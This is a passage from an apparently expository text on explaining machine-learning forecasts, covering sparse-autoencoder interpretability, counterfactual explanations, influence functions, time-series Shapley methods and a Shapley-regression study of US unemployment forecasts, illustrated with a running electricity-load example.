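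### What happens between input and output

Input attributions do not show what the network computes between input and output. In the small load network, h₂ is positive only on hot working days. An analyst who examines h₂ finds this rule, which cannot be expressed by dividing 100 MW between heat and the working day. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the internal parts of a large network represent and how they combine to produce the output. This is much harder than in the small network because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for combinations of units, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the hidden values of the first from a large dictionary of patterns, called features, using only a few at a time.

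MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, applied the technique to a middle layer of GraphCast. Their dictionary had 4,096 features, of which at most 32 could be active at any point on the globe. One feature followed individual hurricanes and typhoons. It detected tropical cyclones with an F1 score of 0.48, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. The best single unit scored 0.01. Strengthening this feature inside GraphCast made the predicted storm stronger, and weakening it made the storm weaker. This is better evidence than a match between maps, because it shows that the network uses the feature.

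Two other features rose and fell with Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is neither an input nor an output of GraphCast, but MacMillan and Ouellette stress that this is only a correlation. Features from an untrained GraphCast with random weights also had daily and yearly cycles, so a seasonal pattern alone reveals little about what the network has learned. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026) questions whether weather models should be described as sums of features at all, since atmospheric processes have thresholds and saturate. *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model* (2026) extends the analysis to all 16 of GraphCast's processing layers and compares the features with physical measurements.

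Large language models have made this kind of work more pressing, because input attributions explain little about them. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the text before it, including the model's own output. An answer of 500 tokens to a prompt of 1,000 would need about 625,000 attributions. Even a good summary of them might show only that the model relied on the words "capital" and "Australia" when it answered "Canberra". The fact is stored in the model's weights, and the scores don't show how the model retrieved it. Researchers have found features in language models that correspond to recognisable concepts, traced how some features activate others, and changed what a model writes by altering them.

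## Counterfactuals and influential training cases

An attribution divides a forecast among its inputs, but an engineer may want to know what would have to change for the forecast to be acceptable. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the inputs that would have produced a specified different outcome. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations for automated decisions, partly with data-protection law in mind. In their example, a bank can tell a rejected applicant with an income of £30,000 that £45,000 would have been enough for the loan, without explaining how its model works.

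### The smallest change that reaches a target

Training adjusts a model's parameters to fit fixed cases. A counterfactual search keeps the model fixed and adjusts the case. For a case x and a target output y′, it looks for the altered case x′ that minimises

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises missing the target, and d is the distance between the two cases. The program solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to the target.

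Suppose the power network in the load example can carry at most 1150 MW, 50 MW less than the forecast for the hot working day. Suppose also that only today's peak, L, may change, and that the distance is the change in L divided by 100. The forecast is then 10 MW above the limit with λ = 0.001 and 1 MW above it with λ = 0.01. As λ grows, L approaches 1100 MW. Changing heat or the type of day instead also works, so there are at least three counterfactuals.

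| Change | New forecast (MW) | Size in raw units | Size in scaled units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature from 30 to 27.07 °C (T = 7.07) | 1150 | 2.93 | 0.59 |
| Today's peak from 1200 to 1100 MW | 1150 | 100 | 1 |
| Working day to day off | 1100 | 1 | 2 |

In raw units the day off is the smallest change, but only because of how the model codes the type of day. The last column divides each change by the input's median absolute deviation, as Wachter and colleagues suggest. This deviation is the median distance of the input's recorded values from their median. On the grid it is 100 MW for L, 5 degrees for T and 0.5 for W, which makes the temperature change the smallest. If the records came from a steadier summer with a deviation of 2 degrees, the same temperature change would measure about 1.5, and lowering today's peak would be the smallest change.

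Wachter and colleagues found the same dependence in a network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. They asked what changes would give each of five students an average predicted grade. With unscaled distances, the program returned meaningless values for race, such as 0.3, like the half working day in the load example. When they allowed only the two recorded values for race, one student's earlier grade average had to rise from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. With scaled distances, the same student's exam score only had to rise from 18.3 to 34.9.

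For both black students among the five, the final answer included being white. Nobody can act on that, but it shows that the prediction depends on race. The utility can't change the weather either, but its engineers learn that an error of three degrees in the temperature forecast could decide whether the load forecast stays within the limit.

No single counterfactual is best for every purpose, so Wachter and colleagues recommend giving several. A program can find them by starting the search from different random points.

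### What extra constraints cost

Designers often add constraints to make counterfactuals more useful. The simplest is to change few inputs. Wachter and colleagues measure distance by adding up absolute changes, which tends to produce such counterfactuals, while using squared changes tends to produce small adjustments to many inputs. With squared changes scaled by standard deviations, the nearest counterfactual for the load example lowers the temperature by 2.1 degrees and today's peak by 26 MW. Changing only the temperature gives a counterfactual that is easier to state but about 20 per cent further from the original day.

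To be plausible, an altered case must resemble real ones. García-García and colleagues warn that an unconstrained search in economics can produce absurd combinations, such as lasting high inflation with zero interest rates and zero unemployment. They describe methods that keep the inputs consistent with historical correlations, but these can exclude useful answers. In the load records where hot days always follow a peak of 1200 MW and cool days a peak of 1000 MW, neither a 27 °C day nor a peak of 1100 MW has ever occurred. The nearest recorded day within the limit is a hot day off, which is more than three times as far from the original case as the change in temperature. A bank testing its reserves against an unprecedented crisis would have the same difficulty.

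Actionability limits the search to inputs the user can change. For the utility, that leaves only today's peak. If the utility can reduce the peak by at most 60 MW, the search finds no counterfactual. The constraint also hides the role of heat, and in the law-school example it would have hidden the role of race.

Causal consistency means that changing one input also changes whatever depends on it. Suppose T were today's temperature and each degree added 20 MW to today's peak. The forecast would then meet the limit if today were 1.8 degrees cooler, compared with 2.9 degrees if today's peak stayed the same. Causal consistency requires a causal model, which Wachter and colleagues leave out because building one and explaining it to the public is very difficult. They add that changing inputs independently suits a person checking their records for mistakes, since a clerk's error in one entry doesn't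 alter the others. But without a causal model, a counterfactual describes only how the forecast would change, and acting on it may not change tomorrow's demand.

### Counterfactuals for a whole forecast path

A forecast often covers many future steps, so a single target value isn't enough to define a counterfactual. *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting* (Wang, Miliou and colleagues, 2023) introduces ForecastCF, which sets a lower and an upper bound for each step and changes the past values of the series until the forecast lies within those bounds.

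1. Run the network on the recent past and mark the future steps whose forecasts fall outside the band.
2. Use backpropagation to find how each past value affects the marked forecasts.
3. Shift the past values slightly in the direction that moves those forecasts towards the band.
4. Repeat until all the steps are inside or the program has made 100 attempts.

Wang and colleagues tested ForecastCF with four kinds of network on six datasets, including cash withdrawals, tourism, share prices and the blood pressure of 1,035 heart patients. They compared it with two simple alternatives, which were to multiply the past values by a fixed factor or to find a training series whose continuation came close to the band. For every combination of network and dataset, ForecastCF put more of the forecast steps inside the band than either alternative, with between 56 and 100 per cent of steps falling there.

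The amount of change varied widely. On the cash withdrawals, ForecastCF got every step of N-BEATS's forecasts inside the band but noticeably altered 92 per cent of the past values. For another network on the same data, it altered only 2 per cent, probably because most of the forecasts were in or near the band from the start. The quantity it minimises includes no penalty for large or implausible changes. The result stays close to the original only because the search starts there and stops once it reaches the band.

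These counterfactuals are also hard to act on. In one example, a shop wants higher sales over the next 12 days, and the counterfactual changes its sales over the past 14. Wang and colleagues suggest that marketing or price changes could produce these changes in sales, but those 14 days are over by the time of the forecast. The counterfactual is better read as a description of the sales history that would have led the network to forecast growth. Wang and colleagues left other inputs, such as price or weather, to future work, and *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables* (2025) addresses them.

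### Why useful advice can't always be stable

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, proved that an attribution method cannot always be both recourse sensitive and robust. Recourse means a change within a person's reach that gives them the result they want. A method is recourse sensitive if its attributions point towards such a change whenever one exists. It is robust if a small change in the inputs never makes its attributions jump, so that two people in nearly the same situation get nearly the same explanation. Under mild conditions, for any measure of benefit that depends only on the model's outputs, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method has both properties.

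The load formula shows why. On a working day, T² rises as the temperature moves away from 20 °C in either direction. Suppose an engineer testing the reserves asks which temperature change of at most 5 degrees would add 15 MW to the forecast. Only colder weather would do so below 19 °C, and only warmer weather above 21 °C. Between those temperatures, either would. To point to the right change, the attribution for temperature must therefore be negative below 19 °C and positive above 21 °C. If it never jumps, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it would point to neither change even though both would work.

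Every method must fail one requirement for such a model. The nearest counterfactual always provides recourse, so it changes abruptly around 20 °C, from a day 3.8 degrees colder at 19.9 °C to a day 3.8 degrees warmer at 20.1 °C. SmoothGrad changes smoothly, but it gives zero at 20 °C, so it offers no recourse there. Fokkema and colleagues also tested a program that rejects profile pictures with too little contrast. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP and gradient methods all produced flat maps that showed no useful change, although darkening the background could have fixed the problem.

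The theorem doesn't apply to every model. If the acceptable cases form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside the set, the nearest one is unique and moves smoothly. With the 1150 MW limit, the acceptable combinations of L and T on working days form such a set. The nearest case can jump when acceptable cases lie on opposite sides of the user, which Fokkema and colleagues expect in most models that aren't very simple.

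They suggest two other solutions. One is to explain the forecast in terms of transformed inputs. If the engineer's input were the squared distance from 20 °C, "further from 20 °C" would be a stable answer, though it leaves open whether to go warmer or cooler. The other is to list every direction that works. If a method must give a single answer about recourse, they would give up stability, because the main purpose of the advice is to help.

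### Removing a past case

Another kind of explanation traces a forecast back to the cases the model learned from. Suppose a utility trains a linear regression on three working days that each followed a peak of 1200 MW. Demand was 1100 MW at 20 °C, 1125 MW at 25 °C and 1210 MW at 30 °C. The fitted line is 1145 MW plus 11 MW for each degree above 25 °C, so the forecast for the hot working day is again 1200 MW.

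The direct way to find out how much a past day matters is to remove it and retrain the model. This is too slow for a large model with many training cases, so Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted an older statistical technique that estimates the result without retraining. The change in the model's parameters after removing case z from n cases is approximately

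(1/n)·H⁻¹·∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the slope of the model's error on that case with respect to the parameters, and measures how strongly the case affects them. H is the curvature of the average error over all the cases, and the higher it is, the less the parameters change. Multiplying the change in the parameters by the forecast's slopes with respect to them gives the estimated change in the forecast. The table compares this estimate with actual retraining. Its last column covers another method that also starts from past cases.

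| Past day | Change in forecast after removal and retraining (MW) | Influence-function estimate (MW) | Contribution to the forecast (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 °C | +10 | +1.7 | +22.5 |
| 25 °C | +10 | +6.7 | 0 |
| 30 °C | −50 | −8.3 | +32.5 |

The estimates have the right signs but are too small, because the method assumes a tiny change and the change here removes a third of the data. With many cases, each has less effect and the approximation improves. For a regression trained on 55,000 images to classify handwritten digits, Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining for the 500 most influential images. The theory also assumes that training has reached a single lowest point of the error. This is usually untrue of neural networks, though Koh and Liang report that the estimates can still be useful. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box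 Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) reports that the error can be large when an analyst removes a whole group of cases, and proposes a correction. A forecaster would face this problem when estimating what a model would predict without data from the 1970s.

### A forecast as a weighted sum of past outcomes

Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2025), in *Dual Interpretation of Machine Learning Forecasts*, use past cases without removing any. A linear regression is usually read as a sum over inputs, but the same forecast is also a sum over past outcomes:

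forecast = Σ wᵢ·yᵢ, with w = k·(K + λI)⁻¹

Here yᵢ is the outcome of past case i, k lists how similar the new case is to each past case, and K contains the similarities among the past cases. The penalty λ keeps the weights small, and I is the identity matrix. The similarity between two cases is calculated by subtracting each input's average, multiplying the two cases' values for each input, and adding up the products.

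In the three-day example, the past temperatures are 5 degrees below average, average and 5 degrees above, and the hot working day is also 5 degrees above. With no penalty, each past day's weight is its difference from the average temperature times the hot day's difference, divided by 50, the sum of the squared past differences. The weights are −0.5, 0 and +0.5. Demand on the three days was 45 MW below average, 20 MW below and 65 MW above, so the contributions are 22.5, 0 and 32.5 MW. Adding their total of 55 MW to the average of 1145 MW gives 1200 MW, as before.

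The cool day raises the forecast because the regression treats it as the opposite of a hot day and reverses its outcome. But removing the cool day would also raise the forecast, by 10 MW, because the remaining two days lie on a steeper line. A day's contribution therefore describes how the fitted model combines past outcomes, and we can't use it to predict what a model trained without that day would forecast.

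A random forest also gives weights to past outcomes, because each tree averages the outcomes in one of its boxes, but these weights are never negative. For a neural network whose last layer is linear, Goulet Coulombe and colleagues apply the formula to the outputs of the layer before it. This reproduced the network's forecasts with over 99 per cent accuracy.

The method suits economics because economic data cover few periods but many indicators. In a presentation of the work, Goulet Coulombe, Göbel and Klieber (2026) used 1,732 inputs and only 252 quarters. An economist can't interpret 1,732 coefficients but knows what happened in 1974 or 2008.

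Goulet Coulombe and colleagues trained several models on US data up to the end of 2019 and examined their inflation forecasts for the following years. Inflation was 4.5 per cent in the third quarter of 2020, but all the models forecast less, some as little as −5 per cent. The models had put heavy weight on the financial crisis of 2008–09, when prices fell. Some also treated early 2020 as the opposite of the late 1970s, so the high inflation of that decade pushed their forecasts towards deflation. The researchers argue that an analyst who saw these weights could have removed the implausible contributions, though these are easier to identify in hindsight.

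In early 2021, as inflation began to rise, two models drew on data from the 1970s and forecast high inflation. One was a kernel regression, which bases its forecasts on similarities to past data, and the other was a neural network structured around an economic theory of inflation. A third model, LightGBM, gave most weight to the years before the pandemic. By the time inflation peaked in 2022, it also gave heavy weight to the 1970s.

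The models that drew on the 1970s early weren't much more accurate overall than a simple autoregression, though the parallel makes a persuasive story. From 2021 to early 2024, the kernel regression's typical error was 97 per cent of the autoregression's, and LightGBM's was 99 per cent. The theory-based network did better, at 90 per cent. In 2022, some models wrongly forecast a sharp contraction in GDP because they gave heavy weight to earlier periods of rising interest rates. The weights have no confidence bands yet, so an analyst can't tell how much of a parallel with 1974 is due to chance.

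## Explaining forecasts made from time series

The load formula uses a single past value, today's peak. Many real models use weeks or years of past values, which forecasters call lags. Ten variables with twelve monthly lags each make 120 inputs. If every lag were a separate player in the Shapley calculation, there would be about 10³⁶ groups to evaluate, and even a perfect calculation would leave the reader with 120 numbers to interpret.

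Many of those numbers would be arbitrary, because neighbouring values are correlated. Suppose yesterday's peak and today's were both 1200 MW. One model multiplies today's peak by 0.5, and another multiplies each of the two peaks by 0.25 and adds them, so both make the same forecast. Against a baseline of 1000 MW for both days, the explanation attributes 100 MW to today's peak in the first model and 50 MW to each day's peak in the second, for the same total. Changing one value at a time, such as resetting a single hour to its average, can also leave a jump that never occurs in practice. García-García and colleagues point out that for LIME it isn't clear whether a nearby case is a neighbouring date or a date with a similar history.

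Relations between variables also change over time. Heat adds more to electricity demand as more households buy air conditioners, so an attribution averaged over twenty years may not fit any single year. A daily forecast for a week consists of seven forecasts, which may need different explanations. In the load formula, the effect of a high peak today halves with each further day, so it matters for tomorrow's forecast but hardly affects the one a week ahead.

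### Grouping and masking the past

Vector SHAP treats all the lags of a variable as one player. The calculation includes or leaves out the variable's whole history, so ten variables can be combined in 1024 ways, however many lags each has. García-García and colleagues report that in forecasts of stock-market volatility the method gave consistent rankings across regions and took much less computing time.

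Grouping inputs can change the explanation as well as the amount of computation. Suppose the load formula added its 100 MW only on a working day when both today and tomorrow are at 30 °C. With three separate players, each gets 33.3 MW, so the two hot days together get 66.7 MW. If the analyst groups the two temperatures as one player, heat and the working day get 50 MW each. The forecast is the same, but the working day's share rises by half because the symmetry axiom gives equal shares to players that contribute equally, and there are now two players instead of three.

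WindowSHAP groups by time instead, treating a stretch such as a day or a week as one player. In an example from García-García and colleagues, a model predicts that a government will default on its debt, and the windows can show whether the prediction comes from a year of gradual deterioration or a shock last week. A more elaborate version uses narrow windows where the attributions are large and wide ones elsewhere.

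TimeSHAP, which Bento, Saleiro and colleagues introduced in 2021, reduces computation by pruning distant history. It splits the past into a recent part and an older part, computes Shapley values for these two players, and moves the split further back until the older part's value falls below a chosen tolerance. It then treats everything before the split as a single player. For example, if a load model gives each past day half the weight of the day after it, a long run of high peaks might contribute 100, 50, 25 MW and so on, counting back from the latest day. With a tolerance of 5 MW, the analyst would keep the latest six days separate, because all the earlier days together contribute about 3 MW.

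Dynamask (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) uses no players. It learns a mask, which is a number between 0 and 1 for every variable at every time step:

1. Blend each value with a substitute, such as the average of its neighbours in time. A mask of 1 keeps the original value and a mask of 0 replaces it entirely.
2. Run the network on the blended series and compare the output with the original output.
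3. Use backpropagation to adjust the mask so that the two outputs become more alike. One penalty limits how much of the series the mask may keep, and another discourages abrupt changes from one time step to the next.

Masking leaves a small part of the history that is nearly enough to reproduce the forecast. Unlike a Shapley value, a mask doesn't show whether a past value raised or lowered the forecast, or by how many megawatts.

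### Tests on forecasting models

In an early test, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), Ismail, Gunady and colleagues built artificial series in which they knew which variables carried the signal and when. They trained several kinds of network to classify the series, then applied gradient methods and other attribution methods. The methods didn't reliably find the signal, mainly because they didn't separate the importance of a time step from the importance of a variable. Results improved a great deal when the researchers scored each time step first and then the variables within it.

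*Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) presents SHAPformer, a network trained with parts of its input hidden so that it can forecast from any subset. The analyst can therefore leave out an input without choosing a baseline or substitute values. The players are the seven previous days of load and each of the other variables. On German load data, that made 13 players and 8192 groups, which SHAPformer evaluated in 0.6 seconds. An approximation that averages over ten random orders took eight minutes on an ordinary Transformer, the type of network behind most language models. SHAPformer's typical error was 266 MW, against 263 MW for the ordinary Transformer, but it took about thirteen times as long to train.

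To check the explanations, the researchers generated a series from known rules and computed the Shapley values of the rules themselves. SHAPformer's importance scores differed from those values by 1.6 percentage points on average. For the ordinary Transformer, the error was 5.4 points with WindowSHAP and 11.1 with Kernel SHAP. These errors depend on how well the network learned the rules as well as on how faithfully the method explains the network, so even a perfectly faithful explanation scores badly if the network failed to learn a rule. SHAPformer underestimated the importance of the month, which could be a fault in what the network learned. On the real data, its importance scores varied more between training runs than WindowSHAP's did.

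Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, try to give each step of a forecast its own explanation without changing the forecaster.

1. Slide a window along the series and record the network's embedding of each window, which is the list of numbers that represents it inside the network.
2. Measure how far the embedding moves at each step. Li and colleagues call this semantic flow.
3. For each step of the forecast, add up these movements over the recent past, giving older ones less weight. Convert the sums into shares for the past values.
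4. Optionally, fit a sparse linear surrogate to altered histories, as in LIME. The program makes these by reshuffling blocks of the series and changing the strength of its cycles, which preserves more of the structure than altering single values.

They tested the method on 72-step forecasts from MOMENT, a large pretrained network. The test replaces the values that an explanation ranks highest with averages. A forecast step passes if replacing these values changes the forecast by at least a minimum amount, and by clearly more than replacing other values does. The table gives the percentage of steps that passed.

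| Data | Random ranking | Attention weights | Integrated gradients | TimeSHAP | Semantic flow | Semantic flow with surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 13.9 | 21.8 | 83.8 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 96.8 |
| Exchange rates | 17.3 | 13.3 | 83.8 | 67.6 | 88.9 | 59.9 |
| Flu-like illness | 17.0 | 15.6 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 67.1 | 50.6 |
| Weather | 7.4 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 64.8 | 96.3 | 72.1 |

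Semantic flow was also much faster, taking 2 seconds on the transformer data, compared with 20 for TimeSHAP and 52 for integrated gradients. Adding the surrogate lowered the pass rate on all four datasets. Li and colleagues attribute the larger drops to strongly nonlinear series, which a linear surrogate can't imitate well. They advise against using the surrogate when checks show that the model isn't approximately linear around the case being explained.

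The scores for semantic flow also need caution. They measure movement in the embedding, not in the forecast, and the explanations for different horizons differ only because the preset weights decay at different rates. The result that recent values matter most for the next hour is therefore partly an assumption. The published formula also conflicts with the published map for the weather data. Under the formula, a value's score can never fall as the value gets older, but the map is concentrated on recent values. The researchers also did not compare their method with a ranking that always puts the latest values first, which might also do well.

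### Foundation models for time series

MOMENT is a time-series foundation model, meaning its developers trained it on many series from different fields so that others could apply it to new ones. Several such models accept a history of any length and any selection of extra variables. In *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) use this flexibility to compute Shapley values by withholding inputs, without the special training that SHAPformer needs. They divide the inputs into seven players, which form only 128 possible groups: four stretches of past load (the last day, the rest of the week, the three weeks before that and everything earlier), temperature, sunshine and a holiday indicator.

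Researchers explained two models, Chronos-2 and TabPFN-TS, on a year of load data from south-western Germany. Without any training on local data, both forecast about as well as a network trained on several years of it, and the explanations matched what engineers know about weather and holidays. These results are reassuring about the models, but they are weak evidence that the explanations are accurate, since a plausible explanation can still misdescribe a model. The researchers also used recorded weather instead of weather forecasts, which may make weather look more useful than it would be in operation.

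An explanation can also score the components of a series rather than periods of time. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) separates a series into a trend and a seasonal pattern and applies integrated gradients to these components. On an artificial series with exponential growth, the method showed that Google's TimesFM gave the trend too little weight, which made its long-range forecasts too low. A developer can act on this finding more easily than on a score for each past hour.

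Other researchers look inside the networks. *Dissecting Chronos* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to an earlier model in the Chronos family. *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* (2026) uses probes, which are simple models trained to read a property of the series from a network's hidden values. A flexible probe may succeed because the property is easy to compute from any version of the data, so the study compares its probes with models given only the raw series. Even a successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the property when it forecasts. *Dynamical Parameters* (2026) therefore generates series from known laws and examines both whether the hidden values contain the laws' parameters and how the forecasts respond to those parameters.

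### Forecasting US unemployment

In *An Interpretable Machine Learning Workflow with an Application to Economic Forecasting*, Buckmann and Joseph (2023) combine several of the methods. They forecast how much the US unemployment rate will change over the next 12 months. Their 2022 Bank of England working paper describes the procedure in detail.

The data come from FRED-MD, a public collection of monthly US indicators, and cover 1959 to 2019. Buckmann and Joseph chose nine inputs by hand: industrial production, consumption, real personal income, share prices (the S&P 500), business loans, the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills, consumer prices, the oil price and the money supply. A tenth input is the change in unemployment over the past year. The models forecast each of the 359 months from January 1990 to November 2019 using only earlier data, and the researchers retrained most of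 them once a year.

The first step compares the models. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points of unemployment.

| Model | Whole period | 1990s | Jan 2000 to Aug 2008 | Sept 2008 to Nov 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting (boosted trees) | 0.559 | 0.460 | 0.466 | 0.718 |
| Support vector regression | 0.565 | 0.470 | 0.489 | 0.709 |
| Random forest | 0.581 | 0.472 | 0.471 | 0.762 |
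| Neural network | 0.589 | 0.468 | 0.503 | 0.762 |
| Autoregression, one lag | 0.608 | 0.472 | 0.503 | 0.811 |
| Autoregression, up to 12 lags | 0.626 | 0.543 | 0.482 | 0.810 |
| Lasso regression | 0.637 | 0.498 | 0.474 | 0.886 |
| Ridge regression | 0.639 | 0.497 | 0.481 | 0.886 |
| Ordinary linear regression | 0.648 | 0.516 | 0.508 | 0.872 |

Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. The form of support vector regression that can fit curves bases its forecasts on how similar a new case is to past cases.

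All four black boxes beat all the linear models over the whole period, mostly because of the years after the financial crisis began. The gain over the simplest autoregression, which uses only past unemployment, is 8 per cent for gradient boosting and less for the others. The evidence for that gain is weak. Forecasts of yearly changes made one month apart overlap by eleven months, so their errors are not independent, and the 359 months contain far less information than 359 independent observations would. In a footnote, Buckmann and Joseph report that when their test allowed for a 12-month horizon, the random forest and the autoregression no longer differed significantly. At horizons of one and three months, the autoregression did as well as the best black box.

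Ten neural networks that differed only in their random starting points also gave different forecasts. The highest and lowest forecasts for the same month were 0.27 points apart on average, so Buckmann and Joseph used the mean of the ten.

### What the models relied on

The second step is to examine the inputs. Permutation importance and Shapley values ranked them differently. In the random forest, for example, the Treasury bill rate mattered more by permutation importance than by Shapley values.

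The two rankings differed mainly because of drift. Permutation importance depends on forecast errors, so an input loses importance if its relation to unemployment changes after training, even if the model still relies on it. When the researchers shuffled the inputs but measured the change in the forecasts instead of the errors, the ranking came much closer to the Shapley ranking. The two methods also agreed well when the models were trained on months from the whole period, which removed most of the drift. Only Shapley values can explain the latest forecast, because permutation importance can't be calculated until the outcome is known.

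Plotting each month's Shapley value against the input's value shows the curve a model has learned. Ridge regression can only fit a straight line, so a rise in share prices lowers predicted unemployment as much as an equal fall raises it. In the four black-box models, a large fall in share prices raises predicted unemployment a lot, but a large rise lowers it only slightly.

The black boxes learned a curve for past unemployment that rises and then falls. A moderate increase over the past year predicts a further increase, but a very large one doesn't. Most months on the falling part were in recessions, although the models had no input for recessions. When the researchers added a recession input and separated its interaction with past unemployment, the interaction lowered the forecast further after large increases. The error fell only from 0.559 to 0.554, which suggests that gradient boosting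 had already learned to treat recessions differently. Ridge regression estimated almost no effect of past unemployment until the financial crisis. It then learned to predict further increases after a rise, because unemployment kept rising for so long.

The four methods work in very different ways, so their similar curves are good evidence that the pattern is in the data. But the models were also trained on later months, so the curves describe the past six decades better than what a forecaster could have known in 2007. The agreement also depended on using few inputs. With all 97 complete series in the database, the curves no longer matched, and the ten most important inputs accounted for only 41 per cent of the random forest's attributions. Compressing the 97 series into two combined inputs reduced the error to 0.52, but nearly every series contributed to both, so neither had a clear economic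 meaning.

### Shapley regression

A model may rely heavily on an input that doesn't help it predict. The third step tests for this with a method that Joseph (2019), in *Shapley regressions*, proposed. The analyst computes the Shapley values φₖ for months that the model wasn't trained on and uses them as the inputs of an ordinary linear regression for the actual outcome:

yₜ = β₀ + Σₖ βₖ·φₖ(xₜ) + εₜ

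A coefficient of 1 means that the attributions are the right size on average. A coefficient above 1 means that the model underestimates the input's effect, and one between 0 and 1 means that the model overestimates it. A negative coefficient means that the input moved the forecasts in the wrong direction, so the test is whether the data rule out a coefficient of zero or less.

In the load example, the model multiplies today's peak, L, by 0.5, so on the grid the peak's Shapley value is 50 MW on days with L = 1200 and −50 MW on days with L = 1000. Suppose that in new records demand rises by only 0.25 MW for each megawatt of today's peak. Actual demand then differs by 50 MW between the two groups of days, while the attributions differ by 100 MW, so the coefficient is 50/100 = 0.5.

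These coefficients don't show how much the model uses an input. Joseph therefore adds a second number, the Shapley share coefficient:

Γₖ = signₖ · average over t of |φₖ(xₜ)| / Σⱼ |φⱼ(xₜ)|

The fraction is the input's share of the attributions for one case, ignoring their signs. The sign comes from an ordinary linear regression of the outcome on the inputs, and stars mark the result of the significance test. On the load grid, the coefficients are 0.52 for today's peak and 0.24 each for heat and the working day.

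For unemployment, Buckmann and Joseph compare gradient boosting with ridge regression. Three stars mean significance at the 1 per cent level, and two at the 5 per cent level.

| Input | Gradient boosting: β | Gradient boosting: share | Ridge: β | Ridge: share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial production | 1.13 | −0.217*** | 2.28 | −0.185*** |
| Share prices | 0.94 | −0.191*** | 0.91 | −0.317*** |
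| Consumption | 1.10 | −0.177*** | 0.97 | −0.173** |
| Past unemployment | 1.44 | +0.175*** | 9.79 | +0.031*** |
| Business loans | 3.09 | −0.066*** | 5.62 | −0.035*** |
| Treasury bill rate | 4.27 | −0.062*** | −6.82 | −0.042 |
| Personal income | −0.39 | +0.040 | −0.66 | +0.138 |
| Oil price | 0.30 | −0.035 | −2.26 | −0.055 |
| Consumer prices | 0.27 | +0.021 | −4.29 | +0.014 |
| Money supply | −8.47 | −0.016 | −18.55 | −0.009 |

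Gradient boosting used its three most important inputs about as strongly as it should have. Its forecasts moved in the right direction in response to the Treasury bill rate, but by less than a quarter of the best amount. Ridge regression gave personal income its fourth-largest share, but the coefficient is negative, so the test does not support relying on it.

The share coefficient can hide a change in direction. It gives past unemployment a plus sign, although gradient boosting learned a curve that rises and then falls. Buckmann and Joseph acknowledge that no single number can fully describe a nonlinear model, and present the curves alongside the table.

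### What a significant coefficient means

A significant result means that the attributions were associated with the outcome in the months tested. It applies only to that period and the range of inputs that occurred in it. Those 30 years contained three US recessions, and the association could be different in a fourth.

Joseph's theory also requires the analyst to test the model on data that it wasn't trained on. According to *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), most applications of SHAP to macroeconomic forecasts use the training data, where an input can look important because the model has fitted noise. A second condition is that the inputs are independent, but production, consumption and share prices tend to fall together. Buckmann and Joseph recalculated the Shapley values of their tree models with a version that accounts for correlations and found little change. Even so, a regression can't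 easily separate the effects of attributions that rise and fall together.

Testing whether a coefficient differs from zero is more reliable than estimating its exact size. Many machine-learning models improve too slowly with more data for the usual confidence intervals around 1 to be valid, but Joseph shows that the test against zero still holds. The finding that the Treasury bill rate matters is therefore better supported than the finding that gradient boosting underestimates its effect by a factor of four.

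None of this shows what causes unemployment. Share prices may fall because investors expect a recession. In that case, propping up the market wouldn't save any jobs, but the coefficient for share prices could still be exactly 1. Joseph explicitly excludes such cases. Someone who acts on a forecast and wants to know what the action will change is asking a causal question, which needs other methods. Buckmann and Joseph suggest using the learned curves as hypotheses for economic models that make causal assumptions.

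### Dividing up accuracy

Shapley values can also divide a model's accuracy among its inputs. The value function v(S) then measures how well the model performs over many forecasts when it has only the inputs in S. An input's share can be negative.

Suppose the load model from the earlier example, which wrongly learned to add 30 MW on odd dates, is otherwise perfect. If the analyst averages out the effect of the date, every forecast is 15 MW too high and the average squared error is 225 MW². With the actual date, half the forecasts are right and half are 30 MW too high, so the average squared error is 450 MW². The date therefore adds 225 MW² of error, although it moves every forecast by 15 MW from the average. Permutation importance gave the date a score of zero, but the Shapley version measures the added error because it compares using the real date with using no date at all.

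The payoff can be any measure of performance. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) suggests R² or the squared error. The players don't have to be inputs. *Postprocessing of point predictions for probabilistic forecasting of day-ahead electricity prices* (2024) divides the accuracy of a combined forecast among the three methods it combines. In 2023, one method contributed more than 75 per cent of the accuracy in both Germany and Spain.

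*The Anatomy of Out-of-Sample Forecasting Accuracy* (Borup, Goulet Coulombe, Rapach and colleagues, 2022) studies the sources of forecasting accuracy. *The Anatomy of Machine Learning-Based Portfolio Performance* (Goulet Coulombe, Rapach and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to investment returns, which are what investors are after. It uses XGBoost to forecast monthly returns on individual US shares from 207 characteristics of the companies. The portfolio buys the fifth of shares with the highest forecasts and bets against the fifth with the lowest. To find what each group of characteristics contributes, the paper calculates how the forecasts change depending on which groups the model can use, and how those changes affect the portfolio and its performance.

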